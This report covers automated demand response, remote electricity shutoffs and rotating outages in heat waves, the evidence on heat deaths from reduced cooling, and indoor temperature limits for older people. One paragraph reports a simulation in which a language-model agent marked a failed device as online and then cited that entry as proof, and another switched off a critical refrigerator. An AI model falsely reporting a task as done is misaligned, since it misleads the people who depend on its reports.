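# Protecting vulnerable people when power and cooling are controlled automatically in heat waves

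## How power and cooling are cut back in a heat wave

When hot weather pushes electricity demand close to the limit of supply, the companies that run the power system can cut consumption in people's homes. A utility can raise the temperature setting on thousands of thermostats for a few hours or, in a severe shortage, cut power to one district after another. Utilities also disconnect customers who have fallen behind on their bills. These disconnections are unrelated to shortages, but they can happen in the same week and also leave homes hot. Software now carries out much of this in all three cases, mostly by following simple rules.

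### Why the strain comes late in the day

Air conditioning drives the summer peak. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, finds that national load is generally highest in the summer months and peaks in the afternoon, when homes and businesses are cooling. Supply is often tightest later in the day, because buildings go on absorbing heat, people return home and switch things on, and solar panels produce less as the sun drops. In EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025), the first record, 758,053 megawatts across the Lower 48 states, fell between 6 and 7 p.m. Eastern time, mid-afternoon on the Pacific coast. The Texas grid reached a record of 91 gigawatts on July 22, 2026. Its average load then stayed above the 2023 record for six weeks of sustained heat, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

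A grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid (2024) explains that the frequency of the alternating current falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. NESO's *What is frequency?* states that Britain's operator must keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz and aims to keep it within 0.2. North American grids work the same way at 60 hertz. If the gap between generation and consumption grows too wide, protective equipment disconnects generators and lines, and the failure can spread. The Norwegian regulator NVE (2025) warns that an imbalance can bring down part or all of a grid, and cites a European fault in 2006 that left many millions without power. Operators cut demand deliberately to prevent such a collapse.

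### Three ways a home loses cooling by decision

Four kinds of organization share these decisions. A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region. A utility runs the local wires and, in most places, sends the bills. An aggregator controls many homes' devices together and sells the reduction in demand. A regulator, usually a state commission in the United States, sets the rules for the utility.

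| | Thermostat event | Shutoff for an unpaid bill | Rotating outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The utility, often because the grid operator expects a shortage; the household has enrolled beforehand | The utility or electricity retailer, under the regulator's rules | The grid operator orders a reduction; the utility picks the districts |
| What software does | Sends new setpoints and later restores the old ones | Flags the debt, issues notices, opens a switch in the meter | Tracks the shortfall and keeps the list of circuits to cut |
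| What a person still does | Calls the event; at home, can usually override it | Sets the rules and negotiates payment; in some systems, starts the command | Gives the order and supervises the switching |
| How long it lasts | A few hours | Hours, days or weeks, until payment or an agreement | Usually an hour or more per district |

Thermostat events are one form of demand response. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering*, by the staff of the federal energy regulator, defines this as customers changing their normal electricity use in response to prices or incentive payments. All demand response, from factories as well as homes, could have met about 6.5% of peak demand in the US wholesale markets in 2024.

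An event can be a minor disruption for a household. In Google's *One click away* (2024), Megan Pell, a customer of the Michigan utility Consumers Energy, describes a day's notice, a few hours of pre-cooling, and then a setpoint up to 4°F (2.2°C) higher during the peak. This happened about three times a summer, and Pell never felt uncomfortable. However, Google sells the thermostat and paid Pell for the interview, and Pell is a financial analyst who volunteered for the program, so the account is weak evidence of how a frail person would fare. Enrollment is voluntary in the programs described in O'Neill's *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Home's Smart Thermostat* (2026), including those in Arizona. Google's customers can change the temperature at any time, but not every program allows this. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?*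 (2026) describes a Colorado woman who could not set her thermostat below 79°F during an event.

A shutoff is involuntary and cuts all power to one home. American utilities carried out 13.4 million residential electric disconnections in 2024, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises energy regulators. The federal survey behind that number did not record how long they lasted, so nobody knows how many homes went a night or a week without power. Individual cases vary widely. Casie Lowen of St. Paul had power again after about a day, while Katherine Korman died after a shutoff in hot weather.

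A rotating outage is the grid operator's last controlled step before a possible grid collapse. The operator tells each utility how many megawatts to drop. The utility disconnects a group of circuits, restores them after an hour or so and moves on to the next group. Air conditioners, fans, refrigerators and medical devices lose power at the same time, even in homes that never enrolled in a program to reduce their power use and have no unpaid bills.

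### From the grid operator to a thermostat

Suppose the grid operator forecasts too little spare capacity for the following evening. It alerts the utilities in its region, some of which have promised it a set reduction in residential demand. A program manager at one utility decides to call an event and enters its start time, length and size in the aggregator's web portal.

Google describes aggregators as switchboards between utilities and the makers of connected devices. The aggregator's software selects the enrolled homes and passes the instruction to the thermostat maker's servers, which send it over the internet to each device. The thermostat may first cool the house below its usual setting. When the event begins, the thermostat raises the setpoint, and the air conditioner stays off until the room warms to the new level. When the event ends, the old setpoint returns and thousands of air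 conditioners start at about the same time, a rebound the industry calls snapback.

The technology does not require a day's notice. Utility Dive reports that a utility can dispatch enrolled households in as little as five minutes through the portal of one aggregator, Renew Home, which controls more than 3 gigawatts of shiftable load. The utility also has a financial reason to deliver the full reduction it promised, which becomes harder each time a resident overrides an event. MISO, the operator of the central US grid, raised its requirements for testing and performance in summer 2026 and increased the cost to utilities of falling short, according to *News & announcements* from EnergyHub, which is also an aggregator.

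### From an unpaid bill to a meter

Oracle's *Supported Service Order Processes*, a manual for software that utilities use, describes how an overdue balance in the billing system opens a collections process that can include disconnection. Before disconnecting a home, the software can apply the utility's own rules, checking whether the home has life-support equipment and whether the season, hour and weather permit a shutoff. These checks are optional, and the utility has to configure them. The manual's examples of bad weather are a midwinter ban and a postal code in extreme cold, which both concern cold rather than heat.

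What follows is quick. Green and Simmins set out the sequence in *Remote Connect/Disconnect* (2010), a technical description of one utility's system:

1. The billing system sends a disconnect request to the head-end, the central computer that communicates with the meters.
2. The head-end routes the request over the meter network to the communications card in the customer's meter.
3. The card passes it to the metering board, which trips a relay inside the meter. The home loses power.
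4. A confirmation travels back along the same path to the billing system, and a second system logs the event.

No step in this sequence checks the temperature or who lives in the house. Any protection has to come earlier, from the billing software or the judgment of the employee who starts the request. Green and Simmins also list "emergency load control" as a use of the switch, so the same relay could in principle be used in a shortage.

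Most American homes now have a meter that could take part in such a system. FERC counted 128.4 million advanced meters at the end of 2023, and 77.3% of residential meters were advanced. The share was about a quarter in New England and about 90% in the states around Texas. The count covers any meter that records usage at least hourly and reports it daily, so it includes some that have no disconnect switch.

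Remote switching changed how utilities disconnect people and how often they do it. Xcel Energy used to send an employee to each home in Minnesota, and it left many debtors connected because the visit cost too much. It began disconnecting remotely in May 2023. The share of eligible customers it cut off rose from under 10% to 29% in 2025, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Xcel is cutting power to Minnesota homes in record numbers* (2025). Debts had also grown, so remote switching does not explain the whole rise. Xcel's process still takes nine weeks and includes calls, letters and offers of payment plans. But an employee no longer comes to the door, where they might notice an oxygen machine or a very hot apartment. Xcel says customers rarely opened the door during those visits.

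Minnesota's utilities commission had to give permission before Xcel could skip the visit. It later extended that permission after the company agreed to new protections, including a ban on shutoffs for debts under $300 and plans to reconnect people on days of extreme heat. In most of Texas, a retailer bills the customer and requests the shutoff, and a separate wires company performs it. One wires company, Oncor, reported 1.24 million residential disconnections in 2024, according to the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog. That figure includes repeat shutoffs at the same address.

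Reconnection can be just as automatic. At a Tennessee cooperative that T&D World profiled, a sufficient payment triggers a reconnect command at any hour, with no employee involved. The cooperative sent about 1,938 such commands a month, and 103 of them, roughly one in twenty, failed at first. Staff resolved nearly all the failures from the office, but on a hot night the affected household has no cooling while it waits.

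### What runs on rules, on forecasts and on learning

Fixed rules still govern most cutbacks to a home's power and cooling. In a traditional thermostat event, staff set the parameters for each type of device by hand, as EnergyHub's *Flexibility & precision* describes. Billing software compares a balance with a threshold and a date with a calendar. These rules are crude, but a regulator can read them and a utility can test them in advance.

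Grid operation depends on forecasting models. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, describes these models alongside simulators that calculate flows on the network, solvers that find the cheapest way to run the plants, and controllers that hold voltage and frequency steady. Aggregators have begun to forecast how homes behave. EnergyHub sorts customers into groups and predicts how each group's consumption will respond to a new setpoint, according to Canary Media's *Fine-tuning how homes can help the grid as virtual power plants*. It can then treat poorly insulated houses differently from well-insulated ones. The Regulatory Assistance Project criticizes the opaque "risk-ranking" that some utilities use in billing to decide whose accounts go to shutoff sooner.

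Machine learning also helps choose the commands. On August 28, 2024, EnergyHub ran a four-hour event for the utility National Grid with 20,000 thermostats and 2,400 home batteries. Its software split the devices into small groups and staggered their start times, so that total output stayed level while no device took part for more than three hours, the limit set in the agreement with customers. EnergyHub's account gives the power delivered and the hours of control but no indoor temperatures. EnergyHub (2026) also plans to make very small shifts in homes that have switched on energy management in their thermostats but have not joined a full program.

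Far fewer homes use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase a reward its designer has defined. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found only 43 days of earlier published field tests in residential buildings. In an occupied Indiana house during the heating season, they tested a learned controller for one month and a controller that plans ahead with a fixed model of the house for another. Energy savings were about the same, 20.9% and 18.1%, with wide margins of error. The learned controller kept the house cooler and drew three complaints of discomfort, one of them while it was still adapting. A test in one house in winter is weak evidence about summer, but the same kind of error in a heat wave would leave the rooms too warm.

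Language models are at an earlier stage. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) put nine of them in charge of a simulated home before, during and after a power outage, with an electric car's battery as backup. Critical devices included air conditioning and breathing machines. The best agents repaired over 90% of the faults that followed the outage, but one model turned off a refrigerator labeled critical. Another could not reconnect a television plug, so it marked the plug as online and then treated that entry as proof that the plug was working. When the researchers used an automatic method to improve the agents' instructions, six of the nine models saved more battery but served critical devices less well. One of the strongest went from meeting 84% of critical demand to meeting 62%.

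### The conflict between cost and the person inside

That last result is a small example of a general problem: a controller that minimizes cost will hold back cooling most in the hottest hours, when power is most expensive. On June 23, 2025, during a heat wave in the eastern United States, the wholesale price in the region's largest market reached $1,334 per megawatt-hour at 7 p.m., compared with a peak of $52 a week earlier, according to Energi Media's *Electricity demand in the Eastern United States surged during heat wave*. Consumers Energy's thermostat events cut demand by about 0.9 kilowatts per home, so an hour of that reduction would be worth $1.20 at the June 23 price and less than five cents at the earlier one. The saving is the same whether the house is empty or has an 85-year-old in it.

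The designer of an automatic controller has to include the people it affects in its calculations. *Towards Affordable Energy* (Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated utility that researchers can use to train demand-response controllers. The training reward can balance utility revenue, consumer costs and grid reliability, with an optional penalty for risky bills, but none of these terms includes indoor temperature.

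Refusing every cut can also put people at risk, because the grid may then need rotating outages. In California's 2022 heat wave, reduced consumption helped the state avoid them, and Google puts the contribution of its thermostat program at 75 megawatts. At a saving of 0.9 kilowatts per home, that means about 83,000 homes were kept a few degrees warmer. If an average home draws 3 kilowatts on such an evening, a rotating outage would have to cut power to about 25,000 homes to save the same amount, then to a different 25,000 in the next hour. An hour without power may warm a well-built house less than a long thermostat event would. But the outage also stops fans, elevators and oxygen machines, and if it starts too late, the whole grid can fail for much longer. A utility can leave a frail person's home out of a thermostat event, but a rotating outage cuts power to every home on the circuit.

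## What happens to health when homes are cooled less

A thermostat event, a summer of saving electricity and a complete loss of cooling expose people to very different amounts of heat, so evidence about one is not enough to determine the health effects of the others. Researchers have studied summer-long saving and homes without air conditioning in some depth, but have barely studied the health effects of thermostat events.

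The body sheds heat by sending more blood to the skin and by sweating, which makes the heart work harder. Many people killed by heat therefore die of heart or lung disease. Doctors often cannot tell that heat was the cause, so researchers count deaths from all causes and compare hot periods with milder ones in the same place and season. They also check whether heat killed people who would have died within days or weeks anyway, an effect called "harvesting".

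### Air conditioning and the fall in American heat deaths

The longest record comes from the United States. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016) matched monthly state death counts with daily temperatures from 1900 to 2004. The extra deaths that followed a day averaging above 80°F (27°C) fell by about 75% over the century, with almost all of the decline after 1960. If the earlier risk had persisted, about 20,000 more Americans would die each year.

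They tested three possible causes: household electricity, the number of doctors per person, and home air conditioning. In their model, air conditioning accounts for essentially the whole decline, and the other two have no statistically significant link to it. Air conditioners were not assigned at random, so states where households bought them early may have changed in other ways that protected people, although the model adjusts for income and long-term trends.

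Other results make it more plausible that air conditioning itself prevented deaths. Air conditioning made no difference to deaths on days below 80°F. It protected people over 65 more than younger people, and it reduced deaths from heart and lung disease but not from car accidents.

The evidence from a later and shorter period is less clear. Bobb, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Heat-related mortality and adaptation to heat in the United States*, found that the deaths attributable to each 10°F (5.6°C) rise in temperature fell from 51 per 1,000 deaths in 1987 to 19 in 2005, but found no statistically significant evidence that central air conditioning explained the fall. Many homes already had some air conditioning by 1987, which left less change to detect, but heat warnings and better medical care may also have contributed to the fall. It is safe to conclude that air conditioning saves lives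 in hot weather, though its exact share of the decline is uncertain.

The American data come closest to the case of no cooling at all, but most homes without air conditioning in 1960 still had electricity for a fan, a refrigerator and often a water pump. A home after a shutoff has none of these, so the historical figures may understate the harm to its residents. But an outage of an hour or two is far shorter than a summer without air conditioning. Coroners' findings and blackout simulations address the loss of power more directly.

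### A season of saving in Japan

Japan went through a natural experiment in using less air conditioning. After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, the country took all its reactors, which had produced about 30% of its electricity, offline by May 2012. The government asked the public to save power from July to September. It told households to use fans where possible and to set air conditioners to 28°C (82°F) when they did use them. This was voluntary, but 71% of people in a Tokyo-area survey said they had raised the setting.

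*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimated how many people died as a result. The method uses differences in savings targets between regions, which arose mainly because some regions had relied more on nuclear power. The Kansai region, around Osaka, had drawn 51% of its electricity from reactors, and its targets averaged 10%. Chubu had drawn 9%, and its targets averaged 3.4%. Okinawa had no nuclear power and no target. A region's past choice of power plants should have little to do with how well its older residents tolerate heat, so if hot days became deadlier after 2011 mainly where the targets were high, the campaign is the likely cause.

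The data cover monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the tsunami damaged most. For each prefecture and month, He and Tanaka counted the days that fell into each of eight temperature bands. In simplified form, their model for one age group is:

death rate = sum over bands k of (βₖ + γₖ × target) × daysₖ + other factors

βₖ is the number of extra deaths from one more day in band k, compared with a day at 15–20°C, when there is no campaign. γₖ is how much each percentage point of the target adds to that number. The other factors control for each prefecture's usual seasonal pattern, nationwide changes from month to month, and local changes from year to year. The model also includes temperatures from the two previous months to allow for harvesting and delayed deaths.

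The campaign's average target was 8.2%. At that level, one more day with a mean temperature above 30°C (86°F) added 0.245 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.093 without the campaign. The increase of 0.152 has a wide margin of error, from about 0.04 to 0.26. For a day averaging 25–30°C, the figure rose from 0.038 to 0.102, so in both temperature ranges an extra hot day added more than two and a half times as many deaths with the campaign as without it.

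Over a year this amounts to about 7,710 premature deaths, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan. About 60% of them, or 4,500 to 5,000, occurred in summer. The rest occurred in other seasons, when people also used somewhat less electricity, so the annual figure overstates the number of deaths from heat.

All of the estimated additional deaths were among people over 65, and about 70% were from heart and lung disease. The effect on deaths among younger people was indistinguishable from zero, but many became ill. Ambulance trips for heatstroke rose by about half on days above 30°C, and roughly as many of the additional patients were aged 20 to 64 as were over 65. The younger patients usually recovered. The campaign did the most harm in poorer prefectures and in hotter ones, where people had presumably come to depend on air conditioning.

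The hottest days were the most dangerous, but they were rare. An average resident had 4.6 days a month at 25–30°C and only 0.27 above 30°C. Multiplying those counts by the mortality estimates for people over 65 puts about nine-tenths of that group's heat deaths on the 25–30°C days. A safeguard that applied only during official heat emergencies would have missed most of these deaths.

He and Tanaka tested several other explanations. The targets had no measurable effect on the number of doctors and nurses, air pollution, local income or the share of older residents. Before 2011, the regions that later received high targets showed no unusual trend in heat deaths. They also shuffled the targets at random 1,000 times, and only about 1% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one. But no one can tell from monthly totals for a whole prefecture who turned off an air conditioner, and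 nobody measured the temperature inside the homes of those who died. The campaign also reduced cooling in shops, schools and workplaces, so some of the harm may have begun outside the home.

#### A contrary result from the same campaign

An earlier study found the opposite. Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017), in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, compared the 15 prefectures where electricity use fell most with the other 32. Before the disaster, the risk of death in those 15 was 17% higher on the hottest days than on a typical warm-season day. Afterward, it was 6% higher. The risk changed little in the other prefectures.

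| | He and Tanaka | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2008–2015 | 2008–2012 |
| Deaths | Monthly, 44 prefectures | Daily from May to September, 47 prefectures |
| Measure of saving | The region's official target, which changed from year to year | Whether electricity use fell by more than 10% in 2011 |
| Definition of heat | Days averaging 25–30°C or above 30°C | The hottest 5% or 1% of local warm-season days |
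| Time allowed for delayed deaths | Two further months | Ten days |
| Result | Hot days nearly three times as deadly at the average target | Heat risk 5–9% lower where use fell most |

Kim and colleagues suggest that public advice helped protect people from the heat. Alongside the electricity-saving campaign, officials and scientists told people to drink enough water, shade their windows and gather in cool places. A second analysis found no link in Tokyo between daily electricity savings and deaths from heat. However, its electricity data combined homes with offices and factories, so it is a poor test of the effect of cooling homes less.

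The studies conflict partly because they cover different years. He and Tanaka found the largest effects on older people from 2013 to 2015, after the earlier study's data end. This is puzzling, since one would expect the most harm in 2011, when the emergency was new. Perhaps people forgot the health advice before they dropped the habit of saving electricity, but neither study tests this. He and Tanaka have the stronger design, with more summers and targets that varied over time. Their evidence makes it likely that the campaign killed older people, but the number of deaths is much less certain.

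Surveys that Kim and colleagues cite also describe how people saved electricity. In the Tokyo region, households ran their air conditioners for 6.4 hours a day in the summer of 2011, a quarter less than before, and set them 1.2°C higher. The shorter hours saved nearly four times as much electricity as the warmer settings, and two-thirds of households cut back at night. Many Japanese homes therefore had the air conditioner off for much of the time, whereas a thermostat event only raises the temperature setting.

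He and Tanaka compare the harm from Japan's energy-saving campaign with the decline in heat deaths in the United States. An extra day above 90°F (32°C) raised the month's deaths in the United States by 0.92% in the 1960s, but by only 0.18% in 1990–2004. Japan's campaign raised the effect of a day above 30°C from 0.12% to 0.31%. The countries and thresholds differ, but by this rough comparison, a season of saving energy increased the effect of a hot day on deaths by about a quarter as much as the spread of air conditioning had reduced it.

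### When cost does the cutting

Japan's government relied mostly on appeals to save electricity. Electricity prices rose by only 5–6% a year, and He and Tanaka attribute just 10–30% of the summer reduction in electricity use to the price increases. This may be why Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), who studied only the price increases, found more deaths in winter but not in summer.

Many utilities now charge more for electricity in the late afternoon and evening, under time-of-use rates. In a study published in *Nature Energy*, Lee White and Nicole Sintov examined how these rates affect vulnerable households. They used a summer pilot in a hot part of the American Southwest, in which a utility randomly assigned households to a flat rate or one of two time-of-use plans. The final sample had 7,487 households, according to Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases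 costs, compromises health for some users*.

Bills rose for everyone on the new plans, but they rose more for elderly and disabled people. Both groups were less likely than other customers to cut their use at peak times or turn down the air conditioning. Disabled people on the new plans reported seeking medical attention for heat more often than customers without a disability. The study reported no such worsening among elderly people, who may have protected themselves by paying for the cooling.

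A household's bill was a poor guide to its health. Hispanic households had smaller bill increases than others but sought medical attention for heat more often. Low-income households also had smaller increases but reported more discomfort, according to Scientific American's *Switching to Renewables Can Hurt Vulnerable Groups*. A utility that checked only for large bills would have missed both groups, who may have kept their costs down by cooling their homes less.

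Random assignment makes this the best-controlled evidence on how peak pricing affects vulnerable people, but it has serious limits. The households had volunteered for the pilot, which covered one season in one place. Seeking medical attention is an imperfect measure of illness because it also depends on insurance and on how worried a person is. With six vulnerable groups and several outcomes to compare, a few differences could have arisen by chance.

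Many people cut back on cooling even without a special electricity rate. The Nicholas Institute's *Five Key Findings* (2026), from Duke University, cites a 2024 federal survey in which 13% of American households said they had kept their homes at an unhealthy temperature to avoid a higher bill. That figure includes homes kept too cold in winter, so the share who go without air conditioning is smaller and unknown. Between 2018 and 2024, the cost of cooling a home rose by an average of more than $15 a year in 376 counties, mostly in California and the Sun Belt, and by as much as $120 a year in parts of inland California. Federal energy assistance gave eligible households four times as much for heating as for cooling in 2024.

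Jiménez (2026) reports in *Senior Citizens in the Rio Grande Valley Are Paying the Price* that summer heat in South Texas is becoming deadlier for older people as temperatures and electricity costs rise. None of this evidence shows how many illnesses rationing causes, but it matters for the design of thermostat events. If an event adds 4°F to every home's setpoint, a home at 74°F goes to 78°F (26°C), while one whose owner already keeps it at 82°F to save money goes to 86°F (30°C).

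### A few degrees for a few hours

None of these studies measured whether thermostat events themselves make people ill or kill them. He and Tanaka note that research on electricity pricing and public appeals has largely neglected health. Recent work on automated events has the same gap.

Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025), in *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, studied smart thermostats during California's ten-day heat wave of 2022. In the first days, demand-response events raised the setpoints of enrolled homes by an average of only 0.4°F (0.2°C), partly because many residents overrode them. On September 6 the state sent an emergency alert to 27 million phones, asking people to reduce nonessential use "if health allows". Overrides then fell sharply, and the average increase reached 1.1°F (0.6°C). The study measured setpoints, running time and overrides, but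 not illness. Its averages also combine homes that overrode the event with homes that took the full increase, so they are a poor guide to conditions in the hottest rooms.

By a rough calculation, an ordinary season of events adds far less warmth than the Japanese campaign did. Three four-hour events at 2.2°C above the usual setpoint, similar to the Michigan customer's summer, add about 26 degree-hours if the room reaches the new setpoint immediately. In Japan, two surveys found that settings rose by 1.2°C and 2.3°C. Over 6.4 hours a day for 92 days, that adds between 700 and 1,350 degree-hours, not counting the hours when people switched the air conditioner off. It would therefore be wrong to apply the Japanese death toll to a thermostat program. But most of the difference comes from the number of days. On a single day, an event can add about as much warmth as the higher settings did in Japan,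 and utilities call events on the hottest days.

The lack of health studies doesn't show whether events in which utilities reduce home cooling are safe or dangerous. A study that found no additional deaths would also prove little unless it were very large. For example, a utility might call ten events on days averaging above 30°C, with 100,000 people over 65 living in enrolled homes. If each event did as much harm as one such day of the Japanese campaign, the ten events would cause about five deaths. At Japanese death rates, about 100 people in a group that size die in any ten days, and that number commonly varies by ten in either direction by chance, so the five additional deaths would not be detectable in the total. They would be even harder to detect if the people who enroll are healthier than average, or if the harm fell on a few people in badly insulated homes who did not know how to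 override the controls.

Better studies are feasible. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) randomized the timing of peak events across households and found that automated homes cut their electricity use five times as much as homes where someone had to cut it themselves. Researchers could use the same design to compare indoor temperatures and calls for medical help between event days and other days. Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues (2024), in *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, have already used ambulance records to study an outage in the Tokyo area. Ambulance calls would also reveal illness in younger adults. The Japanese campaign led to thousands of them being sent to hospital, without a detectable rise in their deaths.

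## Setting an indoor heat limit

Without health studies of thermostat events, a controller's temperature limit has to be based on other evidence. The most relevant evidence is a small group of laboratory trials in which older people spent a day in a warm room. Agencies and city councils have also set maximum indoor temperatures, mostly between 26°C (79°F) and 30°C (86°F), some for health and some for comfort.

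### How the body loses heat

A resting adult produces roughly 100 watts of heat and has to lose it at the same rate. The balance is:

heat stored = heat produced − heat lost to the air and walls − heat lost by evaporating sweat

In a warm room, skin is at about 35°C (95°F). As the room approaches that temperature, the body loses less heat to the air and walls, until it can cool itself only by sweating. Above that temperature, the room heats the body. Sweat cools only when it evaporates, so it cools less in humid air, according to the World Health Organization's housing guidelines (WHO, 2018).

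A small gap between the heat a body produces and the heat it sheds adds up over hours. If a 70-kilogram person produces 100 watts of heat but sheds only 90, their body warms by about 0.15°C an hour. Nobody would notice that in the first hour, but over eight hours it comes to more than 1°C.

Older people sweat less, and their hearts send less blood to the skin. Heart disease limits this flow further. Some medicines have similar effects. Anticholinergics, prescribed for bladder problems and other conditions, reduce sweating, and beta-blockers limit the heart rate. A person with dementia may not think to drink, take off a sweater or override a thermostat. Even without dementia, older adults often fail to report symptoms when they are under greater strain than younger people, according to Health Canada's *Guidance on upper indoor temperature limits* (2026). An override button therefore does little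 to protect the people who most need protection.

Activity also affects how much heat people can tolerate. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* mapped the combinations of temperature and humidity beyond which the body can no longer keep its temperature steady, and found that light household activity narrowed the tolerable range compared with sitting still. Many people are cooking dinner when utilities call demand-response events.

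### Eight hours at four temperatures

Robert Meade, Glen Kenny and colleagues at the University of Ottawa ran the most important trial for setting an indoor heat limit, and reported the main results in *Effects of Daylong Exposure to Indoor Overheating on Thermal and Cardiovascular Strain* (2024). Ten men and six women aged 66 to 78 rested for eight hours at each of four temperatures (22, 26, 31 and 36°C), on separate days and in random order, with relative humidity held at 45%. All were active nonsmokers with no diagnosed illness, and none took medicines that interfere with heat regulation.

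| Room temperature | What it imitates | Core temperature compared with 22°C | Marker of gut damage compared with 22°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26°C (79°F) | The limit that agencies had proposed | +0.2°C | No rise reported |
| 31°C (88°F) | A home without air conditioning on a hot day | +0.7°C | +181 pg/mL, possibly chance |
| 36°C (97°F) | The same home at the peak of a heat wave | +0.9°C | +378 pg/mL |

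The researchers treated a difference of more than 0.3°C in core temperature as meaningful for health. The difference stayed within that limit at 26°C but exceeded it at 31°C. Heart rates also rose at the higher temperatures, and people's blood pressure adjusted less well when they stood up, which makes falls more likely.

The gut results come from *Effects of daylong exposure to indoor overheating on enterocyte damage*, which used the same 16 people. Heat can draw blood away from the gut and damage its lining, and bacterial products that leak through can cause inflammation. The evidence of gut damage is good at 36°C but only suggestive at 31°C, where the rise in damage fell just short of statistical significance. The trial also found no difference in several markers of inflammation. Health Canada nevertheless describes gut damage as occurring above 26°C.

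The trial tested no temperatures between 26 and 31°C, which is a more serious gap for anyone choosing a setpoint. A straight line between the two core-temperature results crosses 0.3°C at a room temperature of about 27°C, but core temperature could actually stay flat until the room reaches 29°C or start climbing at 26.5°C. The trial therefore supports 26°C as a tolerable temperature for healthy older people at rest, but does not show whether 28°C would be much worse.

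It also lasted one day and involved no housework. The Ottawa group has since registered a trial, *Suitability of the 26 °C Indoor Temperature Upper Limit for Older Adults* (2025), to test whether the limit still protects people who are dressed normally and moving about. Few other studies are comparable, because most laboratory studies of older people heat them quickly through exercise, hot-water suits or baths. The review *Experimental research in environmentally induced hyperthermic older persons* found that only eight of the studies it covered (5%) set out to imitate a heat wave.

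Two later trials tested whether a fan could make up for a warmer room. *Effects of ceiling fan use on cardiovascular autonomic function* found a modest benefit at 31°C, where a ceiling fan lowered the peak core temperature of 20 healthy older adults by 0.2°C and their heart rate by five beats a minute. In *Effect of pedestal fan use on serum stress biomarkers in older adults*, the core temperature of 18 people rose by about 1°C over eight hours at 36°C, with or without a fan. A utility should not allow a hotter room just because the resident owns a fan.

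Field studies support the same conclusion but are less precise. Health Canada reviewed six of them. In Quebec, people over 60 without air conditioning had more symptoms, such as headache and trouble sleeping, when their homes were at 28–30°C than at 18–22°C, and still more at 30–33°C. In Seoul, the body temperatures of 20 older people living in tiny windowless rooms rose by 0.21°C for each additional degree. A large German study found more deaths in nursing homes above 26°C, but it used outdoor temperatures. These studies show that warm rooms harm older people, but not that the harm begins at 26°C.

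### Guidance, comfort standards and housing law

In June 2026 Health Canada recommended that homes stay at or below 26°C to protect people aged 60 and over. It calls 31°C a critical threshold and advises avoiding temperatures between the two where possible, especially overnight and on consecutive days. It also warns that 26°C may not be cool enough for people who are very frail or have several illnesses.

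The World Health Organization's 2018 guidelines recommend no maximum indoor temperature, although Health Canada presents its limit as consistent with WHO guidance. WHO's reviewers tried to find out whether people living above 24°C indoors had worse health than people living below it, but found no suitable studies. WHO tells governments to protect people from excess indoor heat and leaves the limit to regional research. A later WHO review, which Health Canada cites, found that many organizations recommend limits of 24 to 28°C.

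Comfort standards give similar temperatures, but these are based on whether people would be satisfied with a room. ASHRAE 55, the main American standard, uses temperature, humidity, air movement, clothing and activity to predict how a group of people would rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). A room passes if the predicted rating is between −0.5 and +0.5. The international standard ISO 7730 gives a comfortable range of 20 to 26°C, and Britain's building engineers recommend at most 26°C in bedrooms and 28°C in other living spaces. However, people who do not feel the heat can be satisfied in a room that is straining their hearts.

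Housing law varies more. Most entries in the table come from the City of Toronto's *Jurisdictional Scan of Maximum Indoor Temperature Threshold Regulation, Required Cooling Equipment Regulation* (2026). The scan is based on public sources, and most of the rules in it were not confirmed with the places listed.

| Place | Maximum | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, from 2030 | 78°F (25.5°C) | Rented bedrooms, if the tenant asks, June 15 to September 15 |
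| British Columbia | 26°C (79°F) | One living space in each new home |
| New Westminster, British Columbia | Average of 26°C (79°F) | One room in each rental, 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., April to October |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 80°F (26.7°C) | Apartments and rented townhouses, June to September |
| Los Angeles County, from 2027 | 82°F (27.8°C) | Rentals in unincorporated areas |
| Tucson, Arizona | 82°F (27.8°C), or 86°F (30°C) with evaporative cooling | Every habitable room |
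| Austin, Texas | 85°F (29.4°C) | Every habitable room, with an exception in extreme heat |
| El Paso, Texas | 90°F (32°C) | Every habitable room |

Most of these rules would not restrain a utility. Under Los Angeles County's ordinance (2025), a rental "must be able to maintain" 82°F. This makes the landlord responsible for what the equipment can do. If a utility holds the room at 85°F for four hours, the landlord has still complied because the equipment can maintain 82°F. New York's rule also concerns capability. A 2025 California law calls for a "safe maximum indoor temperature" in homes but gives no number, although the state housing department had recommended 82°F.

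New Westminster, where 33 residents died in the 2021 heat dome, regulates the indoor temperature itself. Toronto's summary describes the rule as a maximum of 26°C, but the City of New Westminster's *Cooling Requirements for Rental Units* describes an average over twelve hours. Under an average, a hot evening can be legal if the night is cool, because four hours at 29°C followed by eight at 24.5°C average exactly 26°C. A thermostat event that runs past 8 p.m. could still push a unit over the limit and expose the landlord to fines of $200 to $750 a day.

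### Which measure to use

Air temperature is only one part of heat exposure. The alternatives capture more of it but need information that few homes provide.

| Measure | What it captures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | The warmth of the air | An ordinary thermostat |
| Heat index | Air temperature and humidity | A thermostat with a humidity sensor |
| Wet-bulb globe temperature | Temperature, humidity, air movement and radiant heat from sun or hot surfaces | A wetted thermometer and one inside a black globe, or estimates of both |
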